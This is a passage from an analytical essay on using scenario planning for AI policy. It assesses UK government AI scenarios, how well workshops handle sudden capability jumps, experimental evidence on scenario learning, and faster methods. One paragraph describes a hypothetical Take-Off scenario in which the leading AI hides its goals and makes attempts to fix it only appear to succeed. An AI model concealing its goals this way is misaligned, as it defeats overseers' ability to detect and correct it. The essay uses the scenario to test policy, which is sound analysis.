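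The Department of Health and Social Care took a similar approach within a single branch. It fixed capability at a high level and redefined the other uncertainties to suit health policy. Cooperation, for example, came to include whether the UK builds its own AI or buys it from abroad, and adoption came to include whether the health service develops its own skills or gets locked into one supplier's platform. These outcomes can vary widely even when everyone has access to equally good AI. Fixing capability first was therefore not the weakness of the exercise, which was that it ignored the slow branch.

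The main gap in the UK tree is that its fast path has only one scenario, Take-Off, which combines the most capable AI with the worst scores in the set for security, displacement and cooperation. An official reading it could easily conclude that AI beyond expert level must bring all three problems. The Ottawa workshop on national security had three scenarios at that level, which differed in whether people could control the AI and how many companies or states had it. Whether or not these scenarios are plausible, they let participants compare different worlds with equally powerful AI.

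Rising capability may also narrow the range of plausible scenarios. The Government Office for Science warns that the arrangement in Augmented Growth, where AI mainly assists workers, might not last into the 2030s, because the legal and social barriers that keep people involved could weaken. If AI is better and cheaper than people at almost every task, a scenario with few job losses is plausible only if those barriers are very strong. Ownership and cooperation seem less constrained, since one government could control such a system, several could share it, or rivals could each have their own.

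A second fast-path story could therefore keep Take-Off's level of capability and change the rest, using possibilities the office already recognises. Restricted access and legal barriers could keep adoption low, and powerful AI could mobilise countries to cooperate. Adding this story would bring the set to six, which Wack came to think was far too many for managers to use. The office could make room by merging Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but it would then lose its clearest demonstration that equally capable AI can have very different effects.

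## Can the method represent sudden jumps in AI progress?

In Take-Off, the only scenario on the UK office's fast path, AI overtakes human experts at almost everything by 2029. How well a workshop can portray such a future depends on how AI gets there, and people use "sudden progress" to mean three different things.

Fast steady growth has a short, constant doubling time. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, for example, means roughly tenfold growth a year. A scenario team can handle this by placing the ends of the capability scale far enough apart and checking its dates.

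A *discontinuity* is a jump well off the earlier trend. If the next model could handle tasks ten times longer than its predecessor could, a year of progress at the current rate would happen in a day. Growth might then return to its old pace or even stop. A scenario with a discontinuity has to describe conditions before and after the jump, and show how institutions cope when they have had no time to adapt.

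A feedback loop arises when AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The first three doublings then take 9.8 months, compared with 10.8 at a constant rate, so for most of a year the loop is hard to distinguish from steady growth. The first 20 take about 32 months, and the next 20 take less than four. The number of doublings would become infinite at 36 months (3.6 ÷ 0.1), so in practice a shortage of chips, data or something else must slow the loop before then. A scenario team has to decide how strong the loop is and what restrains it.

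### Why the stories favour continuity

Wright and Goodwin explain in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* that intuitive logics tends to filter out surprises. Because participants build each story forwards from the present, an event with no visible cause in the present can't enter it. One of the two ran exercises for a large British defence company, where staff sometimes proposed scenarios with a meteor strike or an alien invasion, and it was unclear where plausibility ended. Similarly, a scenario set might assume economic growth of between −1% and 4%, but nobody can show that those are the true limits.

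Participants also tend to choose familiar uncertainties, such as interest rates or topics in the news. Once they have worked out a chain of causes, the outcome feels more likely than it is. A story with five steps, each 80% likely once the previous one has happened, has only a 33% chance of coming true. A surprise with no such chain seems far-fetched by comparison.

This matters for AI because a jump may depend on a method that nobody has invented yet. A group will readily accept that cheaper chips lead to better AI, but it is likely to reject a story in which an unknown training method makes AI ten times more capable in a month, because nobody can explain the method. Wright and Goodwin cite the writer Nassim Taleb's argument that predicting an invention requires the knowledge needed to start building it.

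Postma and Liebl (2005) argue in *How to improve scenario analysis as a strategic management tool?* that the Shell tradition systematically excludes surprising or paradoxical developments because they look inconsistent. The elimination step in the 2023 UK exercise risked excluding such developments for the same reason.

The record of past scenario studies only partly supports these criticisms. According to the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), van Notten and colleagues compared 22 studies in 2005 and found that half contained no discontinuity. But ten of the 11 that did include one came from an intuitive process, based on group discussion and qualitative knowledge, and none came from a model. The sample is small, and "intuitive" here covers more than intuitive logics. Even so, the comparison suggests that workshops are more likely than formal models to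 produce a discontinuity.

The agency also describes a US national security commission's 1999 review of 20 scenario studies. Eleven of the studies followed Shell's method or a variant of it. All 20 mostly extrapolated current concerns and rarely included developments that could produce startling results. The commission's own main report warned of large terrorist attacks on the United States, two years before the attacks of September 2001. So people at the time could imagine a sharp break, even though the scenario studies rarely included one.

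A method that relies on causal stories may also make early warning signs seem more useful than they are, as Derbyshire and Wright (2014) argue in *Preparing for the future*. If, in a story, advanced AI comes from ever larger data centres, planners will watch data centres and may miss a jump that comes from a better training method on existing chips.

### Proposed repairs

Postma and Liebl suggest building scenarios from a range of trends instead of two main forces. They would also have groups take an unlikely future and ask what would have to happen to bring it about. They recommend deliberately including combinations that seem paradoxical, to test whether they are really impossible. For AI, a group could write a story in which investment collapses but capability jumps anyway.

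Wright and Goodwin suggest that groups work backwards from extreme results. Participants take an organisation's main objectives, estimate the best and worst possible results, and then push both further until they can't think of any way to reach them. It helps to assume that the extreme result has already happened and ask why, because people in a 1989 study thought of more causes when they did this. A health department could imagine, for instance, that half its administrative work was automated in six months of 2028, and then try to explain why. The 1989 finding doesn't show that the resulting scenarios are more accurate.

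Some events, such as natural disasters, would still not fit into any causal story. Wright and Goodwin would list these separately, as crisis managers do, and prepare for them outside the scenarios.

Derbyshire and Wright's 2014 proposal goes further and leaves out causes. They call it "antifragile", Taleb's word for things that benefit from shocks, and say planners could use it alongside scenarios or instead of them. It avoids the problem of unknown causes, but a government also needs to know who would control a powerful AI system and why, and that would be hard to explain with a method that leaves out causes.

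In their later paper, *Augmenting the intuitive logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis* (2016), Derbyshire and Wright still analyse causes but consider more kinds of them. They argue that the standard method concentrates on what Aristotle called efficient causes, the events that bring a change about. Aristotle's other three kinds of cause are what a thing is made of, its form and its purpose. Considering purpose is especially useful for AI, because the leading developers openly aim to build AGI and automate AI research. A workshop can therefore expect them to try many routes to a breakthrough, even if nobody in the room can name the one that will work.

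### How Take-Off handles the acceleration

The UK office's method allowed for very rapid progress. In its Take-Off scenario, automated AI research triggers "rapid recursive improvements", with help from larger models and better algorithms. A group can arrive at this feedback loop by reasoning from the present, since AI developers already use AI in their research.

Automated research appears on all three of the Government Office for Science's capability paths. On the slow path, AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it. On the middle path, AI automates a large share of the research, but returns diminish because computing power and good data are scarce. The process becomes self-reinforcing only on the fast path. The office thinks full automation would probably require AI to produce original insights and to master tasks whose results are hard to check. The three paths illustrate well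 what intuitive logics can do, because they start from the same process and diverge for stated reasons.

The office says much less about the acceleration itself. The story describes leading systems that outperform experts "from 2029 onwards", but doesn't explain how long they took to advance from average human ability, or what officials could have noticed along the way. AI in Transformation Economy also reaches its full ability in 2029. With both changes dated to 2029, the government has at least two and a half years from publication to prepare, and there are at most two years of consequences before the end of 2030.

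The office adds a short outlook for 2030 to 2040. It warns that growth could reach unprecedented levels, more people could lose their jobs, and the US could further restrict access to its AI. Competition over supply chains could also turn into a wider conflict, and misaligned AI could cause devastating harm, possibly on an existential scale. The office doesn't suggest an order for these events or explain how one would affect another.

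Parts of the outlook's account of work also change surprisingly little when AI is more powerful. The office considers it increasingly likely that large-scale automation of physical work will arrive by 2040, both here and in Transformation Economy, where AI only matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. In both scenarios, only half of the workers whom AI replaces find new jobs. There could be good reasons for this, since the office expects liability, safety standards and cost to delay robots in both scenarios. But AI that compresses decades of science into a few years should at least make robots cheaper.

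The office comes closest to describing a true discontinuity in its outlook for Slow Burn. If progress slows because current model designs have reached their limits, developers may later find a new design that works much better, and institutions used to slow progress could be caught off guard. This is the kind of paradox Postma and Liebl recommend, because the slowest scenario leads to the biggest surprise. However, the office places this possibility after 2030, so a department that tests its plans only up to that year will not encounter it.

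### What a policy team can test

A government may be unable to make new policy fast enough in a world like Take-Off. If AI transforms an industry in six months and a relevant law takes two years to pass, a government that starts on the law when the transformation begins will pass it 18 months after the transformation ends. A policy team should therefore test measures that would already be in place, such as powers, contracts, staff and backup systems.

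In Take-Off, a US public–private partnership controls the best AI. Several months later, it gives limited access to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK. The public waits several months more. If AI compressed ten years of scientific progress into one, a six-month delay would equal five years of progress at today's pace. The Ministry of Defence could use these conditions to test whether its plans depend on having the newest systems at the same time as everyone else.

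The Take-Off scenario can also reveal a weakness in policies that rely on a visible warning. In this scenario, the leading AI system hides its goals, its failures look like isolated incidents, and attempts to fix it appear to succeed. A plan to tighten the rules after the first serious accident might therefore never take effect. A team can find this weakness without knowing whether such a system will arrive in 2027 or 2035.

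A picture of 2030 is less useful for testing how a department would respond as events unfolded. For example, it can't show whether a regulator would run out of qualified staff in the third month. The office's exercise on shocks could help, because in it a team considers what would happen if an expected trend did not continue. Its three examples don't include a jump in capability, but a team could easily add one, such as a year's progress in a month. Wright and Goodwin recommend judging options by how flexible, diverse and insurable they are. In this exercise, a contract that a department can cancel at short notice would do better than one that ties it to a single AI supplier until 2032.

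The Department of Health and Social Care wanted its versions of the scenarios to be "more extreme but still plausible", and used its interviews to check that they were credible and complete. Interviews are a sensible way to correct mistakes about hospitals, but a department that removes everything its interviewees find hard to believe will probably remove the surprising developments first.

### The mathematics of 2026

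The office's report, published on 15 June 2026, includes a slow path on which AI systems in 2030 are still limited at producing novel insights. An early test of that path came on 6 October, when OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than a standard approximation is as hard as the hardest problems in a large class called NP. The proof has a formal version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

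The proof contains new ideas. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, as saying that the AI had invented a "completely new bizarre code" for the proof. Moshkovitz also found the paper too badly written to read without AI help.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP. The problem had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. It concerns two similar-looking quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size. The new proofs show that no fixed power is enough for the permanent.

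These results contradict the slow path's claim about novel insights, at least in mathematics, and they came more than three years before 2030. Much of the path is unaffected, because it also has AI struggling with open-ended work, negotiation and sensitive judgements, while these results involved problems that people had posed and formal proofs that a computer can check.

The office could have avoided part of the mistake by logic alone. On the slow path, AI outperforms experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, which include parts of mathematics according to the report's glossary. But an AI system can hardly outperform research mathematicians without producing new insights. The office seems to have associated originality with tasks that are hard to check, such as forming hypotheses and designing experiments. The proofs show that AI can be original in a field where answers are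 easy to check.

### A jump or a trend that people misread?

Some of the evidence points to a jump. In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who follows AI closely, judged that models were at about the level of contest problems. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, that view was obsolete by May. Later results shocked even experts with high expectations. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the effort needed to multiply two large n × n matrices grows as n to the power of 9/4. Mathematicians had never managed to rule out a power of 2, and Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had not expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

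But several steps came between contest problems and these proofs. On 20 May an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and says human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. By early August an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten more significant problems. Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* treats this as one more item in a steady stream of news. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success.

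The later breakthroughs had intermediate steps too. In October, OpenAI showed that a power of 9/4 was enough for matrix multiplication, seven weeks before it proved that no lower power would do. AI also made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain solutions of an equation all lie on one line. Mathematicians knew that these solutions were less than 1/2 away from the line, and AI reduced the maximum distance to 3/8 before proving in November that it is zero. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recounts being asked by a dinner guest, the night before news of the full proof, whether a full proof was still several years away. Aaronson mentioned the partial result and advised against being sure.

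Steady improvement can also look sudden when people judge it by famous problems, because a proof counts only when it is complete. Suppose a proof has 20 difficult steps and an AI system has the same chance of getting each one right. At 80% per step, it completes the proof about 1% of the time, and at 95% this rises to 36%. Publishing results in batches adds to this effect. OpenAI dated its Unique Games paper 23 September but released it two weeks later with results on hundreds of other problems, so outsiders saw several weeks of progress in one day.

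On balance, the evidence favours a fast trend that most people misread. Two companies proved VP ≠ VNP on the same day, with slightly different bounds, which would be less likely if the cause were a single lucky discovery. But nobody had a good measure of AI's ability in research mathematics before May, so it is impossible to say exactly how far the results were from the earlier trend. The UK workshops could hardly have taken account of the Erdős result, which OpenAI announced only 26 days before the report came out. But the report mentions early signs that AI was getting better at original insights, and the office could have allowed for more improvement of this kind on its slow path.

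If a scenario team misread a trend, it should raise the bottom of its capability scale and check the other fields in which computers can verify answers. A real discontinuity would instead be a reason to prepare for jumps whose causes nobody can yet identify.

### Including a jump without predicting its date

Practitioners can reply that a scenario doesn't have to predict when a jump will happen. This reply works well for measures that are cheap to keep ready and work whenever the jump comes. A measure that costs c a year and would prevent a loss of B is worth funding if h × B is greater than c, where h is the yearly chance of a jump. For example, an emergency team that costs £1 million a year and could prevent a loss of £1 billion is worthwhile if the yearly chance is above 0.1%. Officials who think a jump is at all plausible can agree that the chance is that high without agreeing on a date.

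The reply is weaker for expensive measures. If preventing the same loss costs £200 million a year, preparation is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a jump is above 20%, and reasonable people will disagree about whether it is. Timing also matters for measures that take a long time to build. With a 20% chance each year, there is a 49% chance that the jump will happen before a three-year programme is finished. For retraining schemes, new power stations or research on controlling advanced AI, officials need at least a rough idea of when a jump might come, which scenarios without probabilities don't provide.

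## Is it enough that scenarios are meant for learning and not for prediction?

Practitioners can answer the objections about speed, expertise, linked uncertainties and sudden jumps in the same way, by saying that scenarios are for learning. On this view, a scenario set is meant to change what decision-makers notice, so it can go out of date and still have served its purpose. Wack wanted Shell's managers to question and rebuild their mental picture of how the world worked. Farber and Lakhtakia quote Schwartz, who described the aim as "not an accurate picture of tomorrow, but better decisions about the future". According to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), Kees van der Heijden, another Shell planner, held that a good scenario gives an organisation a new viewpoint on its own concerns.

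Suppose a benefits agency worked through the UK's AI 'Wild West' scenario in 2025 and realised that criminals could use cloned voices to pass its telephone identity checks. If the agency then changed the checks, the exercise helped it, even though part of the capability scale behind the scenario was already going out of date.

Rafael Ramírez and Angela Wilkinson, who set out the Oxford approach to scenario planning, go further and recommend scenarios for conditions that are turbulent, uncertain, novel and ambiguous, because experience and past trends are then a poor guide. AI fits all four. If they are right, the pace of AI, which Michel thought was a reason to give up scenarios, is a reason to use them.

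Critics said that scenarios could lose touch with reality and become dangerous. Kahn replied, in a passage that Farber and Lakhtakia quote, that a scenario is a device for disciplining the imagination, that critics should blame an unrealistic scenario rather than the method, and that even an unrealistic scenario can help a discussion by showing that something could not happen. The last point holds only if a participant can tell that it could not happen. One bad scenario proves little, but AI progress has overtaken, or begun to overtake, the low end of the two UK capability scales and the OECD's scale. A fault that recurs like this needs a more general explanation, though workshops may not be the cause, since the OECD relied on interviews and trends.

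### Do scenarios change people's judgement?

The claim that scenarios help people learn can be tested, and Schoemaker did so in *Multiple scenario development* (1993). MBA students picked business figures that mattered to them, such as a profit margin or a market share, and gave a best estimate with a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. People tend to be overconfident and make such ranges too narrow, so this looked like an improvement. Schoemaker attributed it to the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed story makes an outcome feel more likely than it is. This bias would lead people to take extreme outcomes seriously and so offset their overconfidence. But the study had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges on a second attempt even without the scenarios.

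In a later experiment, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found the opposite. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things like Chicago's murder rate and the world's population 50 years ahead, and those who had used scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) reviewed the literature in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* and found only three experiments on scenarios and managerial judgement, all with students.

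They therefore ran three of their own with working experts. American transport agencies wanted advice on which roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next 30 years, and invited hauliers, shippers, planners and others to one-day workshops. The research team had written four scenarios by the usual method of crossing axes. A few days before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. In the morning, the experts worked in groups, each on one scenario that the team had assigned largely at random. In the afternoon, they compared all the scenarios. They answered the same questions again after each session.

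In a workshop at a seaport, where experts judged 15 investments, average confidence hardly changed, from 81.1% before to 81.4% after. However, 70% of individual answers changed in some way, and the direction depended on the scenario. Among answers that changed after the morning session, 63% became more favourable when the group had found the investment useful in its scenario, compared with 47% of changed answers overall. This result is slightly circular, because the same experts' votes decided which investments counted as useful. Experts who had been completely certain beforehand, and who might have needed the scenarios most, changed their answers only about half as often as average.

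The most important result for AI came from a workshop at a federal agency, where 27 experts chose between four ways of funding each of 13 types of infrastructure, from committing to specific projects to setting aside money for later. Support for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, and support for one of the more flexible ones rose from 12% to 23%. If technology is hard to predict, people who leave a workshop wanting to keep their options open have learned something useful. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the statistical test treated the 351 answers as independent although they came from only 27 people.

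Phadnis and colleagues had no control group either, and some experts would presumably have changed their minds after any day of discussion with colleagues. They also didn't measure how long the effect lasted. This is a problem for the learning defence, which depends on the lesson lasting after the scenario is out of date.

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports the most favourable result. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools. However, Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and people who enjoyed an exercise may well think they decided better because of it.

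Later research has not settled the matter. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) call experiments on scenario planning "extremely rare" and report that they too failed to reproduce Schoemaker's result. They think evidence is mounting against the conjunction fallacy as the explanation. *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020), a review of the wider literature, found that most publications claim the method is effective but rarely support this with robust evidence. In one field study, companies that used scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but successful companies may simply have more time and money for scenarios.

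The World Economic Forum (2023) attributes the mixed results to differences in the exercises that researchers tested, and expects skilful scenario planning to stop people from believing in a single most likely future. This could be true, since exercises do differ. But unless practitioners say in advance what counts as skilful, they can blame any failure on a lack of skill, much as Kahn could blame the particular scenario.

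We can learn little about AI from this research. Schoemaker's students considered business figures, Kuhn and Sniezek's considered slow social trends, and the transport experts considered assets that last for decades. None of these experiments was designed to test scenarios on a fast-changing technology, where practitioners say scenarios matter most.

### What is known about effects on AI policy

Most evidence from AI policy is about whether scenarios are used, and the Government Office for Science names no decision that its widely used scenarios changed. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that the office next wants departments to ask, among other things, how they would meet their objectives in each scenario, where their plans would fail, and what they would need to measure to tell which future was approaching. Written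 answers to these questions would be the best evidence available, because they would show what a department believed before and after the exercise.

Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) similarly presents its scenarios as tools for questioning assumptions, not as predictions. The Ottawa workshop on national security ended with advice that governments should immediately assess the most challenging scenarios, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota hoped their report would lead to more detailed scenario planning. More planning is a reasonable first result, but it does not in itself change a budget or law.

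Wide use shows that officials find the scenarios worth their time, but whether the lessons influence decisions depends largely on the organisation. The European Environment Agency, which reviewed 52 studies of scenario planning, warns that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if they contain irrelevant information, lack support or have no firm place in the organisation. Phadnis (2025) likewise finds in *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* that many organisations fail to apply the lessons to their strategic decisions.

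A scenario exercise can even make people less willing to change. According to *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, this can happen when scenarios concentrate on futures that are bad for the current strategy and participants can't find a good alternative. They relieve the stress by playing down the threat and carry on as before. The deliberately uncomfortable first UK set ran this risk. The 2026 set should be safer because it includes a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth.

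A department could test the effect on its own staff fairly cheaply. It could ask 60 officials to recommend a policy, then give half of them a day with the scenarios and the other half a day-long expert briefing on AI. It could ask all 60 again the next week and after six months. Comparing the two groups would show whether the scenarios had any effect beyond that of an ordinary briefing, and the last round would show whether that effect lasted.

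### Learning the wrong limits

Even if such a trial found a large effect, it would not show that officials had learned anything true. The transport experts moved towards whatever suited the scenario they were given, and the team had assigned those scenarios without regard to which was most likely. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and postgraduates first received real but one-sided information about the business environment. This information could dramatically alter how they saw the future and what scenarios they wrote. The accuracy of a scenario's contents matters more when the scenario has a stronger effect on people's views.

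The range that a set of scenarios covers is a claim about the world, even if nobody should read any one scenario as a forecast, as practitioners usually answer. A team can be wrong about the lowest and highest plausible levels of AI capability for 2030. An official may regard all five UK stories as imaginary and still conclude that a plan which works in all five will work in 2030. The Government Office for Science encourages this conclusion when it writes that the real future "will include elements from each scenario". This is a prediction, even though the same list of principles says that the scenarios are not predictions.

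The office's shared baseline makes departments' plans easier to compare, but it spreads any mistake in the limits across government. If the health and defence ministries each made their own assumptions about AI, their mistakes would probably differ, and a meeting between them might expose the disagreement. With a common baseline, they would agree, and their agreement would look like evidence that the baseline was right.

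An experiment on the wording of the standard instructions suggests one reason why the limits go wrong. Practitioners ask for "plausible" extremes because they expect the word to stretch people's thinking further than "probable" would. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. They recruited 264 people with degrees and showed them diagrams of the forces behind UK house prices and COVID-19 deaths in England, along with the figures for August 2021. Participants then gave a high and a low value for a date in 2022. Some were asked for "probable" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones. The table shows the average gap between the high and low values.

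| Wording | House prices, simple diagram | House prices, complex diagram | Monthly deaths, simple diagram | Monthly deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | £66,000 | £85,000 | 5,100 | 5,200 |
| Plausible | £100,000 | £83,000 | 4,000 | 10,700 |
| Surprising | £174,000 | £213,000 | 39,900 | 10,100 |

For house prices, "surprising" roughly doubled the gap, while "plausible" made little difference compared with "probable". The figures for deaths are less convincing because a few enormous estimates probably inflated the 39,900, and "surprising" did no better than "plausible" with the complex diagram. The participants were also non-experts who worked alone for about 20 minutes, so a workshop discussion might broaden people's thinking more. Still, the house-price result is a warning for the UK office, which defined the ends of its 2023 axes as "plausible but extreme outcomes".

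A wider range would only partly solve the problem with AI. If participants treat "plausible" as "probable", they will set the top of the capability scale too low, and asking them for a surprising outcome should raise it. But the bottom of the UK scale failed because AI passed it years early, and asking for a surprisingly weak AI would lower it further. To fix the bottom, a team needs current evidence about what AI can already do.

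### Decisions that take a decade and decisions that take a month

How much a dated or mistaken scenario matters also depends on the decision. Some choices bind a government for years, so it has to make them before it knows how AI will develop. Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016), in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, call infrastructure an ideal subject for scenarios because planning and building it take several years and most of the assets last for decades. Officials can easily reverse other choices, so they can try something and see whether it works.

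A government might, for example, consider a £1 billion power line to a region where companies may build data centres. Securing land and planning permission would take five years and cost £100 million, and construction would take another three years. If the government commits to the whole project in 2027, it could lose £1 billion should the demand never come. If it waits until 2032 to see what happens, it can't open the line before 2040. If it pays for the first stage in 2027 and decides on construction in 2032, it risks only £100 million and can still open the line in 2035.

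A scenario exercise could help a government see the value of this staged option. In Augmented Growth, a shortage of computing power holds back automation, so a region with spare electricity would attract investment. In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts the supply of chips, and data centres might stand half empty however much power they had. Comparing these two futures gives a planner good reason not to plan for only one. Six months of workshops delay an eight-year project only slightly, and it matters little whether a given model arrives in 2028 or 2029. The transport experts' shift towards flexible funding suggests that people can learn such lessons from scenarios.

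The UK set has an obvious weakness for this purpose because its full scenarios end in 2030, five years before the line would open, and only short outlooks go further. Wack's team fitted its delayed-disruption scenarios to the timescale of oil investments. By that standard, a grid planner needs full scenarios for 2035 and beyond, even if they have to be vaguer about AI.

Choosing an AI model is very different. Imagine a department that uses AI to summarise responses to public consultations and can change supplier every month. If a poor model wastes £20,000 of staff time a month, waiting six months for a scenario report before switching would cost £120,000, compared with £20,000 if the department switched after one month. The models in the report would also be out of date by then. The department would do better to keep 200 old responses with good summaries, test each new model on them, and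 switch when one is clearly better. This takes a few days and doesn't require a view of what 2030 will be like.

Scenarios could still help with the contract. Two American companies lead the field in the Transformation Economy scenario, while many suppliers compete in Open Frontier. An official who had considered both would want records in a format that other systems can read and a few staff who can still do the work themselves, as well as the right to leave at short notice. These terms can last for years after the first model is gone.

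School curricula mix slow and fast decisions in the same way. A pupil who starts secondary school in England at 11 in 2027 will leave at 18 in 2034, and before that someone has to write the courses and train the teachers. In Slow Burn, office workers spend less time on routine tasks and more on framing problems and checking results. In Transformation Economy, AI displaces many of them. A curriculum that prepared pupils mainly for routine digital work would serve them badly in both scenarios, and a ministry can learn that without knowing when either might happen. Guidance on which AI tools pupils may use is a faster decision, because the ministry can rewrite it every term.

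In defence, a single ship can involve both slow and fast decisions. A navy may keep the hull, power supply and wiring for 30 years but replace the software many times. Scenarios are useful for the parts it can't easily change. In Open Frontier, much of the world depends on Chinese systems, while in Take-Off the US controls the best AI. Both scenarios give a navy reason to leave spare power and space for computers and to avoid equipment that works with only one supplier's AI. For the software itself, the navy would learn more from regular trials at sea than from a workshop.

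So the learning defence is strongest for slow, expensive commitments, which are also the decisions where false limits do the most damage. A department that misjudges a model can correct the mistake within a month, but one that builds a power line based on a false upper limit for AI will live with the result for decades. In the grid example, the government can reconsider in 2032, before it spends the remaining £900 million. It should then set new limits from fresh evidence, because the officials who took part in the 2027 workshops will remember the old ones.

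## Can the method be speeded up or combined with others?

A government that wants to reset its limits based on new evidence can't run a full workshop cycle every few months. It could shorten the workshops, generate the scenarios by computer, or revise existing scenarios whenever certain events occur. It could also use other methods, such as forecasts and role-play, alongside scenarios or instead of them.

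### Shorter exercises

A group can save time by exploring less. In *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios*, Ramírez, Lang and colleagues (2025) describe a process that starts from the future managers already expect, instead of a long list of driving forces. They call this expected future the *ghost scenario*. It underlies an organisation's current plans, often without being stated. A tax authority, for example, may assume that most people will still earn wages in 2035, although nobody has written that down.

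Planners first decide who will use the scenarios and for what. They use company documents and talks with managers to list the assumptions in the ghost scenario, then agree with senior managers on three to five to challenge. Next, they research how each of these assumptions could fail, develop scenarios from the alternatives, and make sure the intended users work with them. Generative AI helps with these last three steps, and workshop participants check the research and the scenarios.

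Fazer, a Finnish maker of confectionery, bread and other foods, had started by asking what it would do if sales or profit margins fell sharply. These questions were about the company itself and did little to broaden anyone's thinking about the world around it. The planners then interviewed senior managers and listed 15 shared assumptions, many about supplies of raw materials. In late March 2024, 20 senior staff from departments such as procurement, research and marketing spent two days working on eight of these assumptions.

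A month later, within two months of starting, the team had about six scenarios. It later dropped a few that added little. In one scenario, climate change badly damages the crops Fazer depends on, and the countermeasures fail. The company had mainly thought of climate change as a reason to cut emissions, so the scenario drew its attention to its suppliers. The team used a language model to make the short workshop descriptions more engaging and to argue why each future might not be plausible. Outside experts then reviewed the results.

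Two months is a real improvement for a topic like AI. At METR's November 2026 rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about 1.5-fold in two months, compared with 3.2-fold in six. But generative AI probably accounts for only part of the time saved. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that it cut the time needed to produce the narratives and videos by half at Fazer and by 40% at the British insurer Unum. They give no figure for the whole process, and two of the four authors work for these companies.

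Unum's exercise dealt more directly with AI. It began in January 2025, with a one-day workshop in February, and executives received the scenarios in March. Unum sells benefits through employers, so AI's effect on employment matters to it. In the executives' ghost scenario, AI disrupted employment only moderately. Workshop groups received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI creates skilled jobs or that it causes widespread displacement of workers, and worked out how these could come true by 2040. The final scenarios were the ghost scenario and three alternatives, based on two uncertainties, how AI affects jobs and how much the government intervenes.

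That is close to the consultants' grid and has the same weakness. The two uncertainties are linked, because a government is more likely to intervene if AI puts many people out of work. The faster process also doesn't supply technical knowledge, so if nobody involved knows that a belief about AI is doubtful, nobody will choose to challenge it.

Both companies kept a workshop and mostly saved time on writing, which may be a mistake. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* reports that participants in another exercise, who wrote their own scenarios about AI, generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Someone who has to explain how one event leads to the next may discover that two of their beliefs conflict. If a language model writes the explanation instead, its fluent prose can hide the conflict.

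Unum's planners found that three-minute AI-generated videos helped executives understand the scenarios quickly and in the same way. But executives can share an understanding of a scenario without having debated whether it could happen. Workshop groups could write the causal steps themselves and leave only the polishing to AI, which would keep most of the time savings. Senior people also need to take part in the workshops. Phadnis attributes the neglect of Shell's first scenarios to a small group of planners who involved too few of the company's leaders.

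### Scenarios from a search program

Abdelwahed and colleagues automated the story-building step in October 2026 with a program called Polyscene. An analyst writes down which events can happen, what each requires and what it changes. The analyst also lists what each actor wants, what the organisation cares about, which drivers distinguish one scenario from another, and what the organisation expects to happen. Finally, the analyst limits the number of events in a story.

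The program then searches every sequence of events within that limit. It rejects a story if an actor does something for no reason, if events are unconnected, or if the situation contradicts itself. It also rejects stories that leave the organisation's concern unchanged or end just as the organisation expected. From the rest, it returns one story for each distinct ending.

A simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis shows how this works. The two drivers are whether the oil producers' cartel stays united and whether the Middle East is at war, so there are four possible endings. The organisation expects a united cartel at peace, which leaves three others. With a limit of three events per story, Polyscene finds two stories. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the American economy grows. The third ending,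 a divided cartel during a war, takes four events, so it appears only if the analyst raises the limit.

Abdelwahed and colleagues measure the diversity of a set of scenarios by counting its distinct endings. Anyone can check this number, and using it stops a set from filling up with variations on one story. But two routes to the same ending count as one scenario. A rise to superhuman AI over three years would count as the same scenario as a rise over three months, although a government would need very different plans for them.

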